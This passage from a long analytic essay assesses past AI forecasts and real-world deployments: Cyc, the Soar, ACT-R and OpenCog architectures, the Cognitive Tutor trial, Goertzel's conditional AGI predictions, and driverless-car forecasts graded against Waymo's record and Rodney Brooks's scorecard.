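The schedule slipped unevenly. The date hardly moved between 1989 and 1990, and as of 1990 the schedule had barely slipped overall. From 1990 to 1995 the date moved from about 1995 to about 2005, or two years for each year that passed. Over the next six years it moved by only two more years.

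These rates depend on a few forecasts, and the events they predict don't match exactly. If the 2001 forecast of complete human knowledge by 2011 replaces the one for 2007, the average rises from 1.0 to about 1.3. The expected date of widespread use slipped faster, from about 2000 in the 1989 forecast to 2025 at the earliest in the 2005 forecast. That is a delay of 25 years over 16 years, or about 1.6 years per year. All these forecasts came from one project and one theory, so counting each miss as a separate failure could overstate the evidence about AI forecasts in general.

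### What forty years of work produced

By 2022, Cyc had grown to about 30 million assertions, and had cost about $200 million and taken about 2,000 person-years of work, according to Liu. Liu got these totals by collecting every figure in Lenat's publications and talks, Cycorp's own material and news reports. Most of the numbers therefore come from the company, and no outsider has audited them.

The total effort was about 13 times the 150 person-years in the 1985 plan. The comparison is a little unfair because the plan counted only the people copying and editing articles, while the later total includes programmers and work for customers. But the system was meant to need less and less human labour as it grew, and the project kept needing people for decades.

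The cost of adding an assertion is a better test of the crossover. If Cyc had begun to learn mostly by reading, the cost should have fallen close to zero. Liu estimates that it fell from about $5 before 2010 to $0.70 after 2015. These estimates are hard to reconcile with other figures in the same essay. Cyc had cost about $60 million by 2002 and had about 1.5 million assertions in 2001, or about $40 per assertion.

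Even if the sevenfold fall is real, Liu suggests a simpler explanation: newer assertions may have come mainly from customers' business rules, which are easier to translate into logic than knowledge people have never written down. The number of assertions has been doubling about every six years. At that rate, Cyc would reach 100 million assertions around 2032, 25 years later than the date Lenat gave in 2001.

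The number of assertions in a system is a poor measure of how much it can work out. Lenat called the exact number "a red herring". Cyc had entries for about 1,000 occupations, and it used one general rule, that most of them don't overlap, in place of a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". A better-organized knowledge base can therefore be smaller, so a target of 100 million assertions was never a good measure of human-level knowledge.

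### What customers used

Cycorp sold its technology to companies and government agencies for many years. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported that Goldman Sachs had used Cyc to monitor its computer systems and that the Cleveland Clinic had experimented with it in medical research. A document leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency had used Cyc to look for terrorist threats in international communications. Until about 2010, roughly half of Cycorp's funding probably came from military and intelligence agencies.

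The Cleveland Clinic project is one of only two that Liu found described in any detail. Doctors typed questions in English, and Cyc turned them into database searches. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives the example "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". A pericardial window is an opening that surgeons make in the sac around the heart. Common sense could help here, because the doctor presumably means an infection soon after the operation, not ten years later.

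Lenat offered some evidence that it did help. In 2019 he said that the Cleveland project had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in its knowledge base. If that is right, the project reused a lot of older knowledge, but it didn't necessarily need common sense, because the older assertions could have included medical terms and vocabulary. To find out, someone would have to remove the common-sense rules and see how many questions the system then got wrong. A comparison with an ordinary medical search program would show whether Cyc gave the clinic any advantage. Neither result appears in the published accounts.

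The other well-documented system, the Terrorism Knowledge Base, ran from 2004 to 2008. It held information on more than 2,000 terrorists and 6,500 attacks. An analyst typed a question, Cyc returned fragments of a formal query, and the analyst picked the ones that matched what they meant. Cyc could then search the records and show the chain of reasoning behind each answer. This was useful, but the analyst did part of the interpretation that common-sense knowledge was supposed to let Cyc do.

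Cyc's record in generating scenarios for possible attacks is also mixed. Press coverage credited it with predicting that terrorists might send anthrax through the mail, six months before it happened. It also proposed that al-Qaeda might attack the Hoover Dam, which is hundreds of kilometres from the sea, with 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. A program that generates many scenarios will sometimes be right, so the anthrax prediction means little without a list of all the other scenarios Cyc generated.

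Liu concludes that every known commercial use relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and search, and that Oracle or IBM could have supplied equivalents. Cyc's design partly supports this. It had more than 1,000 specialized reasoning programs and one general one, and the system ran faster without the general one, which Cycorp switched off in 2010. Specialized programs can still use common-sense facts, though, so Liu's conclusion about what customers relied on is plausible but unproven.

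These uses show that Cyc was more than a laboratory exercise. On the scale from pilot to net effect, it probably reached sustained deployment with at least some customers. Lenat said Cycorp had always been profitable and never taken on debt, which is unusual for a small AI company. There is no evidence that Cyc affected a whole industry.

By 2016 Lenat was trying to reach a wider market through Lucid, a company formed to sell applications of Cyc. MIT Technology Review reported that Lucid was developing a personal assistant and working with banks. It described the system as ready to go to work, but Cyc's commercial prospects still depended on products in development and talks with possible customers.

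### Failure, or a lack of evidence?

Liu calls Cyc a failure that may never reach "intellectual maturity", and found no sign by 2025 that it had begun to learn as planned. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher who saw little value in hand-written knowledge of any kind, called it the most notorious failure in the history of AI. Ernest Davis, who is much more sympathetic to symbolic AI, wrote in 2016 that most AI researchers also saw Cyc as a failure.

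Davis and Gary Marcus, another supporter of symbolic methods, had made a more limited criticism in 2015. They thought it was very difficult for an outsider to tell what Cyc had achieved, because Cycorp had published so little and had never released a systematic evaluation. Davis later suggested that the company choose any task it liked and show Cyc doing it well. Cycorp could have picked the task after seeing the results, so the test would have been easy to pass if Cyc had clear strengths.

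Others admired the attempt without much evidence that it worked. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, who favors symbolic methods, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment", but he also admits in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he never managed to use it. Academic users of ResearchCyc, a version for researchers, reported that a trained specialist could need several minutes just to choose the right context for a new fact.

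In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues wrote that they might fail in some ways but expected to learn from it, and Lenat later recalled knowing that they "had little chance of success". He also left open whether Cyc was necessary and said experience would settle the question. These admissions make the project look like a more reasonable gamble, but they don't improve the later forecasts, which gave dates with little indication of the odds.

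Language models learn language from text without anything like Cyc's knowledge base, although Lenat had argued that programs could not do so without a large store of hand-entered knowledge. They now routinely work out who "they" are in sentences like the one about the demonstrators, which he had written that statistics would not do. He was right that understanding language requires a great deal of background knowledge, but wrong that people would have to enter it by hand.

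In 2023, Lenat and Marcus made a different case for Cyc, arguing that language models produce plausible answers that are not always correct, and that explicit facts and rules could make AI more trustworthy. In this argument, Cyc is a partner for learned systems rather than the foundation they all need. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) describes a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource as a goal AI researchers still have, and names Cyc as the precedent.

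Secrecy makes a complete assessment of Cyc impossible. Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable* describes the work as conducted "largely in quarantine", with little outside review. Between 2014 and 2016, Cycorp removed most of its technical documentation from the internet. In 2017 it stopped distributing OpenCyc, explaining that people had confused this fragment of Cyc with the full system. ResearchCyc ended in 2019. Several organizations evaluated Cyc privately but never published the results.

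The missing evidence could show that Cyc reasoned better than its critics think, or that some customers saved money they never reported. Neither finding would make the forecasts of 1989 to 2001 correct. If Cyc had learned everything humanity knows by 2011, it would have been extremely valuable, and Cycorp, which was looking for customers, would have had strong reason to show it to them.

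## Cognitive architectures: Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog

Cyc's builders put most of their effort into writing down what people know. The builders of cognitive architectures started with mechanisms for using knowledge and left each application to supply the knowledge. Soar and ACT-R led to systems that people outside the laboratory used, but their builders made very few dated predictions. OpenCog's founder made several, but there is much less evidence of anyone using his systems.

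### How Soar chooses and learns

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the first version of Soar in 1982. It builds on work from the 1950s, when Newell helped write the General Problem Solver. A Soar program stores a description of the current situation in *working memory* and its skills in a long-term memory of if-then rules.

Suppose the program has a tap, a five-litre jug and a three-litre jug, and must end up with exactly one litre in the small jug. *NL2GenSym* (2025) explains Soar with a puzzle of this kind. The program repeats one cycle:

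1. Input: it registers that both jugs are empty.
2. Propose: its rules suggest every action that fits the situation, here filling either jug.
3. Select: other rules express preferences between the actions, and Soar picks one.
4. Apply: it carries out the changes that the chosen action makes in working memory.
5. Output: it sends any command to the outside world, such as opening the tap, and starts again.

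The program can do this in four actions. It fills the small jug, empties it into the large one, fills the small jug again, and pours from it until the large jug is full, which leaves one litre in the small jug.

At the start, though, the program may have no rule for choosing between the jugs. This is an *impasse*. Soar then creates a subgoal, "decide which jug to fill", and can use the same cycle to simulate what follows from each choice. When it finds that filling the small jug leads to a solution, it returns to the main task. In a process called *chunking*, it also identifies the facts the decision depended on and turns them into a new rule: if both jugs are empty and the goal is one litre in the small jug, prefer filling the small jug. The next time the puzzle comes up, the new rule settles the choice, so there is no impasse.

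Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, point out that chunking makes a program faster on similar problems without widening the range of problems it can solve. Chunking can also produce so many rules that the program slows down.

### A goal without a deadline

Newell had co-written the talk that predicted a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was more careful about Soar. His list of what a complete architecture should do has no dates. It includes behaving flexibly, working in real time, using a large store of knowledge, learning, using language and being aware of itself. Laird has worked on Soar for four decades, and his paper *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) gives Soar's primary goal as the "development of general AI agents with complex cognitive capabilities", also without a date.

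Soar's builders therefore made no known forecast of human-level AI that could be checked. Their caution meant that they didn't repeatedly miss deadlines as Lenat did, but also that their funders had nothing like the 1985 Cyc plan to measure progress against. Soar would be missing from any collection of dated predictions, as would most early AI papers, because they gave no timetable.

### Simulated pilots

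Soar's best-known application is TacAir-Soar, a program that flies simulated military aircraft. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began developing it in 1992 with money from DARPA. Most simulated forces of the time relied on a human operator for judgement calls, but TacAir-Soar took a mission order and then flew, fought and answered the radio without help.

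In *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report that TacAir-Soar, a program built on Soar, flew all the simulated US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours in an operational training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War 1997. They describe the program as deployed at two military laboratories, one at a naval air station and the other an Air Force laboratory in Mesa, Arizona.

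*Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises* (Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison) reports that TacAir-Soar flew more than 200 sorties in a five-day exercise at Mesa in July 1998, alongside pilots in four F-16 simulators. During the first two days, it shot down more enemy aircraft than the trainees did. This hurt the exercise because the fighting kept the program's aircraft from reaching their targets. By the end of the week, the trainees protected those aircraft so well that they almost always reached their targets. One pilot who had lost his leader joined up with an aircraft flown by TacAir-Soar and followed it for some distance before a controller corrected him.

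Nielsen worked for the company that sold the program, so his account is not independent. The trainees' progress is weak evidence that TacAir-Soar trains pilots well, since a week of practice against simpler simulated aircraft might have helped them as much. The program also understood only a limited vocabulary. At a demonstration later that year, a pilot using imprecise phrases let his simulated wingman drift out of sight. When he ordered it to turn, the wingman asked him to authenticate the order and kept flying the wrong way.

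TacAir-Soar clearly reached the pilot grade on the scale of effects. Whether it reached sustained deployment is doubtful, because the Mesa laboratory existed partly to try out new training technology, and a DARPA programme for moving research into use helped pay for the work. Nielsen and his co-authors open their paper by saying that moving from demonstration to operational use is one of the hardest steps for a new technology. They planned to merge the best of the technology into the Air Force's regular training network, but wrote only that this phase was "a military/industrial secret".

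Soar Technology, where Nielsen worked, was spun off from the University of Michigan to bring these programs into regular military use. Washington Technology's *Forward Slope acquires AI software integrator* (2023) dates the company's founding to 1998 and reports its sale to a defence contractor. Now called SoarTech, it still lists the Soar architecture among its technologies. MTEC, a consortium for military medical research, gives it between 51 and 250 employees and lists two recent awards, worth up to $4.8 million (2024) and $4.0 million (2025).

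The awards are for tools to plan medical countermeasures and to monitor the animals and insects that spread disease. It isn't clear from their titles whether the software runs Soar, so it would be a mistake to count every contract as a deployment of the architecture. But the company has won contracts for more than 25 years, so its customers must value its staff, and Soar has probably had some influence through those staff.

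### How ACT-R works

ACT-R, developed by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, resembles Soar, but its main purpose is to model how people think, including their delays and mistakes. It separates *declarative memory*, which holds facts such as "3 + 4 = 7", from *procedural memory*, which holds rules for doing things.

To model a child adding 3 and 4, ACT-R holds the problem in a *buffer*, a slot with room for one item. It compares its rules with the contents of all its buffers and selects one rule, favouring those that have proved useful. This takes about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour. Here, the selected rule starts a search of declarative memory for a fact about 3 and 4. When the fact arrives in another buffer, a second rule writes down 7. If the search fails, a rule for counting on fingers may apply instead.

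Whether the model retrieves the fact depends on the fact's *activation*, which rises with recent and frequent use. In the standard version, a use *t* days ago adds 1/√*t* to a sum, and activation is the logarithm of that sum. A use four days ago adds half as much as one yesterday. Researchers can use activation to predict reaction times and errors, then compare the predictions with results from real people.

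As far as is known, ACT-R's builders also never forecast a date for human-level AI or for everyday use. This is natural for a project whose success depends on matching laboratory data.

### The Cognitive Tutor

The ACT-R group also built tutoring programs, which the company Carnegie Learning turned into a product called the Cognitive Tutor. The algebra version contains rules for the steps students take, including common wrong ones. If a student changes 3*x* + 4 = 19 into 3*x* = 23, the tutor can match the step to a rule for adding 4 instead of subtracting it, and give a hint about that mistake.

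The tutor also estimates which rules a student has learned. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that she knows how to remove a constant from one side. Students who know the rule get such a step right 90% of the time, and those who don't get it right 20% of the time. Each correct answer multiplies the odds that she knows the rule by 4.5. After two correct answers the odds are about 20 to 1, or 95%, and the tutor can move her on. This calculation leaves out what she learns between answers. Teachers call this approach *mastery learning*.

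Carnegie Learning sold the software with textbooks, and the guideline was two days a week at the computer and three in ordinary class. American schools used it for years, so it easily reached sustained deployment. Good evidence of its effect took longer. In What Works Clearinghouse (2009), the US Education Department's review service examined 14 studies of the software and found only one that met its standards, a trial with 19 classrooms in Oklahoma.

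### A $6 million trial

In 2007 the Education Department began paying for a much larger test by John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. It included nearly 18,700 students in 73 high schools and 6,800 in 74 middle schools, across seven states, according to *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018). The researchers matched similar schools and randomly assigned them to use the Cognitive Tutor course or keep their existing algebra course. Each school took part for two years, with new students in the second. Teachers got four days of training, the same as teachers at any school that bought the course.

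| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| High schools | No significant difference | About 0.2 standard deviations better |
| Middle schools | No significant difference | Similar gain, but not statistically significant |

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* reports that the second-year gain in high schools would move an average student from the 50th to the 58th percentile. This is better evidence of a net effect than anything available for XCON or Cyc, because the comparison schools show what would have happened with existing courses, whereas DEC and Cycorp's customers had no comparison group.

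The evidence isn't conclusive, however. What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026) combines results for grades 8 to 12 and marks neither year's difference as significant, although the second-year scores still favour the tutor. The service's reviewers have also disagreed on whether the trial is sound. A review in December 2025 rejected it because the groups might not have been similar enough, but reviews in May 2026 accepted it without reservations. The reviews may concern different parts of the trial. Still, a prediction that a government review would confirm that the tutor works could have been right or wrong depending on which review it named.

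### How much of the gain belongs to ACT-R?

The schools adopted a package of software, textbooks and training. RAND could not determine whether the software or the overall programme had raised the scores, K-12 Dive reported. Teachers in the Cognitive Tutor schools also reported more group work and student presentations, while teachers in the other schools kept to lectures.

Israni and her co-authors studied the software's records from 18 of the high schools and found that the typical student spent 33 hours on it in the first year and 24 in the second. The gain appeared in the second year, when students used the software less, which makes it harder to explain. More students also moved on without mastering a section that year, often because a teacher moved them, and this seems to have lowered their scores. Sales and Pane had earlier found that students likely to master their sections may have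 gained less from the course than others. But students who attempted more sections gained more, so the software probably had some effect.

ACT-R's link to the tutor's results is less direct. The tutor took from ACT-R the idea that a skill consists of many small rules that people learn one at a time, but it didn't need a complete simulated mind with ACT-R's buffers and timings. A programmer who had never heard of ACT-R could have listed the steps and common mistakes of school algebra, though perhaps years later and less thoroughly. The RAND trial didn't compare the tutor with one that kept the textbooks and exercises but lacked the model of the student's thinking, so it couldn't measure how much ACT-R contributed.

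There is therefore good evidence that ACT-R influenced the Cognitive Tutor through people and ideas, and fairly good evidence that the tutor helped some students. The size of ACT-R's effect on those students is unknown. The Cognitive Tutor would probably not qualify under the criterion drafted earlier for Soar, which counts only systems that run the architecture's code.

Carnegie Learning still combines textbooks with AI software, and its *2023 ESSA Math Research Report* (2023) cites the RAND trial in the company's favour. Newer tutors use language models, which can respond to a student without a hand-written rule for each mistake. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year randomized trial of one such tutor, Khan Academy's Khanmigo, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students assigned to it gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The Cognitive Tutor's gain was larger,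 at 0.2, but it replaced the whole algebra course, while Khanmigo was only part of students' remedial sessions.

### OpenCog and Ben Goertzel's dates

Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), has worked on a line of related designs since around 2000. His company Novamente built the first, OpenCog followed as an open-source project in 2008, and OpenCog Hyperon is the current version.

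OpenCog stores what it knows in one large network, in which each item has numbers for how certain and how important it is. Novamente's virtual dog, which could learn to play fetch, shows how a cycle might go:

1. The system adds what it perceives to the network: there is a ball, and the owner is pointing at it.
2. It concentrates on the items that matter most for its current goal, such as praise.
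3. It looks for a procedure that has tended to achieve that goal in similar situations, and finds "bring the ball".
4. It runs the procedure and adjusts the numbers according to the result.

Several methods work on the same network, including logical reasoning and a search that improves programs by simulated evolution. Goertzel expects that when one method gets stuck, another will help it.

His forecasts are more ambitious than any made by the builders of Soar or ACT-R. He uses "Singularity" to mean the point at which AI overtakes people and starts to advance extremely fast.

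| Stated in | Forecast | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | "Ten years to a positive Singularity (if we really, really try)", the title of a talk | 2016 | It didn't happen, and nobody can say whether "we" tried |
| 2020 | AI is at a "turning point", with rapid advances towards AGI to follow | The next few years | Right about the pace, but too vague to score |
| 2024 | Human-level AGI is "quite plausible" in "the next three to eight years" | 2027 to 2032 | Open |
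| About 2024 | Superintelligent AI could exist by 2029 | 2029 | Open, but "could" can't be wrong |

The 2020 statement appears in Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020). General-purpose AI did advance quickly in the following years, but through language models trained on huge amounts of text, and OpenCog had little to do with it. Futurism gives the range as three to eight years. NeuroLogica Blog's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024) was already discussing Goertzel's predictions by 7 March 2024, so the range should run from early 2027 to early 2032. TechRadar gives a narrower range of three to five years, and IFLScience gives the date as 2029.

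Between 2006 and 2024, the predicted date moved from 2016 to about 2029, the middle of the newer range. That is a delay of roughly 13 years over 18 years, or about 0.7 years per year, compared with 1.0 for Cyc. This rate is only a rough guide because only the 2006 prediction came with a condition.

### Why "if funded" is hard to fail

In 2020 Mind Matters summarized Goertzel's view as being that money and infrastructure were the only real obstacles to AGI. People seeking support for a project often make claims like this, and they can be sincere, but such claims are very hard to prove wrong.

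Imagine a developer who says, "With $50 million, we will build human-level AI in ten years." Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone provides the money, and that the project is certain to fail even if someone does. The forecast is worthless, but it has only a 10% chance of going on record as a failure. In the other 90% of cases the condition is not met, nobody can grade the forecast, and the developer can go on saying that the idea never got a fair chance. In general,

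> chance of a recorded failure = chance that the condition is met × chance of failure if it is met

A vague condition also lets a developer excuse a failed prediction. If $30 million arrives, or the $50 million arrives three years late, the developer can say that this was not what they meant. "If we really, really try" is worse, because the failure itself looks like proof that people didn't try hard enough.

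A conditional forecast also sounds more encouraging than it is. If a developer is 60% confident of success with funding and 2% confident without it, and the chance of funding is 10%, the overall probability of success is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02, or just under 8%. The developer should state both the 60% and the 8%, because an investor deciding whether to fund the project needs the first figure and someone who wants to know whether human-level AI will arrive needs the second.

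A forecast that depends on funding can be fair if it names the amount, a deadline for receiving it, a test of success and a judge. Forecasters should also list the forecasts that lapsed, so that readers can see how many were never tested. Cyc is one of the few projects that got large, lasting support, and it still missed its dates. This one case doesn't show what money would have done for OpenCog, but it is a reason not to assume that OpenCog lacked only money.

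### Hyperon in 2025 and 2026

*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) claims that the design "possesses the breadth and complexity to achieve AGI at the human level and beyond". Goertzel and his co-authors also expect AGI to "defy achievement" by simpler designs, including any that centre on the language models of the time. They give no date for either claim. They say they were optimistic long before it was fashionable.

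Their claim about language models looks weaker than it did in 2023, because systems centred on such models have improved enormously since then. But the claim hasn't clearly failed, because researchers still disagree about whether any of these systems is human-level. Hyperon remains a research project. No known independent evaluation from 2025 or 2026 shows it matching those systems, and no well-documented customer relies on it. The forecast for 2027 to 2032 doesn't depend on Hyperon, since it would also come true if another group built the machine.

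### Eighty-four architectures

Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog make a poor reference class because they are famous. Kotseruba and Tsotsos tried to cover the whole field. They estimated that about 300 cognitive architectures existed, at least a third of them active, and examined 84 in detail. Around 2016, 49 of the 84 were still active, meaning their developers had published a paper or updated their code or website within the previous year.

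That makes 58%, but this isn't a survival rate for new projects, because the 84 exclude those that collapsed early. To be included, an architecture generally needed a working program, several peer-reviewed papers and at least one practical application. It then needed only one paper a year to count as "active". The count is now about ten years old.

The 84 architectures had more than 900 applications between them. More than a third reproduced psychological experiments, and nearly a quarter involved robots, often in rooms simplified with brightly coloured objects or printed barcodes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos write that architectures are mainly research tools and that "very few are developed outside of academia". They don't count how many of the applications were used outside the laboratory.

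In robotics, all the industrial uses of cognitive architectures in the survey came from RCS, which ran a crane, a workstation for cleaning and deburring parts, and an automated stamp distribution centre for the US Postal Service. Outside robotics, the survey mentions Grok, a commercial product for monitoring computer systems, and a system for finding part designs at Boeing, each built on a different architecture. Counting Soar and ACT-R, at least five of the 84 architectures, or 6%, had some use outside the laboratory. The true share is probably higher, because military planners also used several of the others to model the workload of helicopter crews and similar problems. But a single customer is enough for an architecture to count here, and nothing in the survey shows an effect on a whole industry.

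The survey is also discouraging about human-level AI. None of the 84 systems came close to having even the limited set of abilities that Kotseruba and Tsotsos looked for. Most needed a separate model or new settings for every new task, so success at one task did not help with the next. Researchers had been calling for tests in more realistic settings since the early 1990s, but the problem was still largely unsolved.

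Kotseruba and Tsotsos excluded deep learning, the training of large neural networks, from their survey because its results at the time were separate solutions to practical problems rather than a unified framework. That was a fair description in 2016. Within a decade, single systems built on neural networks could write programs, translate and discuss pictures, which is closer to what Newell wanted than any of the 84 architectures in the survey had come.

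### Soar with a language model

Some researchers now combine cognitive architectures with language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses Soar's division of memory and decision procedure as a plan for programs built around a language model. In such a program, the model replaces most of the hand-written rules, and the architecture controls what the program remembers and when it acts.

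Soar can also be the main system, with a language model supporting it. *NL2GenSym* uses language models to write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language, a job that specialists used to do by hand. *CogRec* (2025) presents a product recommendation system that queries a language model whenever Soar reaches an impasse. Chunking then turns the answer into a permanent rule, so Soar need not repeat the query.

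A language model could ease Soar's old shortage of knowledge, since chunking alone could add only what the program could work out itself. It also creates a new risk that Soar may store a wrong answer from the model and repeat it long after a better model would have answered correctly.

Soar, ACT-R and OpenCog are research prototypes, and their builders seem to offer designs without forecasting when they will succeed. Goertzel is again the exception, with a forecast of human-level AI by 2029. He thinks language models alone will not lead to AGI but could be one component of it, perhaps within Hyperon. If such a hybrid reached human level by 2029, his forecast would be correct, but a grader would still have to determine whether the architecture or the language model had contributed more.

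## Driverless cars and automated radiology

Cyc and the Fifth Generation project may have missed their dates because symbolic AI relied on hand-written rules. We can test that explanation with driverless cars and programs that read medical scans, because both learn mostly from examples. People made confident forecasts about both in the 2010s, and nearly all the forecast dates have now passed.

### Promises for 2016 to 2025

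Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from 0 to 5. A level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person can. A level 4 car can drive with nobody at the wheel, but only in certain places or conditions, such as a mapped part of one city in good weather. Forecasters in the 2010s often didn't say which of the two they meant.

Most of the forecasts below by Elon Musk of Tesla and John Zimmer of Lyft appear in Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*. Musk's dates of 2018 and 2021 come from the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), and the Japanese plan comes from VanderMey's *Prediction* (2015).

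| Stated in | Forecaster | Forecast | Conditions | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | No limits stated | 2017 |
| 2015 | Robot Taxi | A taxi service without human drivers (tentative) | Japan | 2016 |
| 2015 | Musk | A fully autonomous Tesla, then approval by regulators | No limits stated | 2018 and 2021 |
| 2016 | Musk | A Tesla drives itself across the United States | One trip | 2017 |
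| 2016 | Zimmer | Most Lyft rides are in autonomous cars | Lyft's whole service | 2021 |
| 2016 | Zimmer | Private car ownership nearly ends | Major US cities | 2025 |
| 2016 | Ford | A taxi service using cars with no steering wheel | Mapped areas only | 2021 |
| 2019 | Musk | A million robotaxis on the road | No limits stated | 2020 |

None of these forecasts had clearly come true by its date. Brin's is the most debatable, because Google's car project, by then called Waymo, was giving volunteers rides in Phoenix in 2017, with an employee at the wheel.

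Some forecasts missed by much more than others. In October 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in some suburbs of Phoenix, so Ford's forecast was right about what a car could do in a limited area by 2021, though Ford itself did not achieve it. Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis was much further off, since Waymo had only about 3,000 cars five years after his deadline. Zimmer's forecast for 2021 was also far off, because even in 2025 Waymo's trips equaled less than 2% of the roughly 800 million rides Lyft's passengers take in a year.

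Keenable's list contains 44 missed forecasts but leaves out successful ones, so it can't give a failure rate. A better sample comes from Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that 18 had come due by the end of 2025 and that none had come true, even late.

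The 18 predictions weren't independent, because the executives were all betting on similar technology at the height of the same excitement. If they had been independent, a true success rate above 15% would have made it unlikely that none would succeed. Brooks also had a reason to choose bold predictions, since he uses the chart to show how strong the hype was, and he grades them by a strict definition of "self-driving".

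### Paid rides in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. According to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), it operated in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026 and gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as in 2024. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week.

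Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Rides over the whole third quarter were 3% lower than in the second. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May after several safety incidents and only began returning to them at the end of July.

Its competitors are far behind. In mid-2026, Amazon's Zoox served small parts of two cities, and Tesla's taxis still had an employee on board or following in another car, according to Brooks in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

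Waymo also publishes evidence that its cars make driving safer. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). The figures cover 271.3 million miles in five cities, up to June 2026. Waymo made the comparison itself, but modest errors in matching the roads or counting the crashes wouldn't eliminate such a large gap.

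Driverless taxis are therefore in regular public use, on a scale that Cyc never reached. They arrived several years after most of the promised dates and in a small share of the promised places.

### A sceptic who grades himself

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, a list of predictions that he promised to grade every year until 2050. He thought that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration (Brooks, 2018). He gave most events a "no earlier than" date, and gave a few a "by" date as well.

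| Event | Brooks's date | What has happened | His grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | Not before 2021 | California allowed Cruise to start one in June 2022 | Right |
| Services covering larger areas in 10 major US cities | Not before 2025 | Waymo passed 10 cities in 2026 | Right |
| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 15 cities by October 2026 | Right, graded early |
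| A service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | Not before 2032 | Waymo had something very similar in San Francisco by 2024 | "Hemming and hawing" |
| A major city keeps human drivers out of a sizeable area | Not before 2027, but by 2031 | No city has done so | First date right, second in "grave danger" |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right, but too optimistic |

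Brooks predicted how slowly the services would spread from city to city much more accurately than the executives did. But a "no earlier than" forecast fails only if the event comes early. Someone who forecast "not before 2100" for every event would have a perfect record so far, but would not have helped a city decide whether to plan for driverless taxis in the 2020s. Brooks partly allows for this by marking some of his forecasts as too optimistic when the event still hasn't happened years after his date.

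He has also sometimes been too pessimistic. In January 2026 he expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten during the year, but it reached 15 by October. His prediction about 50 cities is still very likely to hold, since Waymo would have to more than triple its cities in 2027 for it to fail.

The dispute is over the San Francisco service, which arrived eight years before the date Brooks predicted. He doesn't count his prediction as a miss. He says the companies haven't delivered what they promised, because Waymo's staff can advise the cars remotely. In calvinfo's forum thread on the *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one commenter called this "rules lawyering". Another replied that the companies were the ones rules lawyering, because the "disengagements" they report to California leave out remote help. Waymo told the columnist Hiltzik that its software always controls the car and that remote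 staff only choose among options when the car requests help.

How often driverless cars get remote help matters for grading predictions about them fairly, but companies kept that number secret for years. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven operators a senator questioned would disclose it. Brooks wrote that people believed the cars got help every few miles. The California data that Hubbard later analyzed show 161,824 stops with remote help over 33.3 million miles, or about one every 200 miles. The total could be higher because cars may also request help without stopping, but "every few miles" now looks doubtful for Waymo.

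Brooks should probably have marked the San Francisco prediction wrong. His 2018 wording said "driverless" and didn't mention remote advice, and Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for its 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. In mid-2026 he also decided to count services with remote help when grading his prediction about 50 cities, and by that standard the San Francisco service counts too. His prediction for 2021 then holds only because Waymo's rides near Phoenix, which began three months too early, were in the suburbs.

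Some of his grades for AI research are also generous. He predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as fulfilling this, although they are a form of deep learning. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), another forum thread, a commenter suggested that he move his predictions to a site such as Metaculus. An outside grader would still have had to decide what "driverless" meant, but their reputation wouldn't have depended on the answer.

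### Hinton's advice about radiologists

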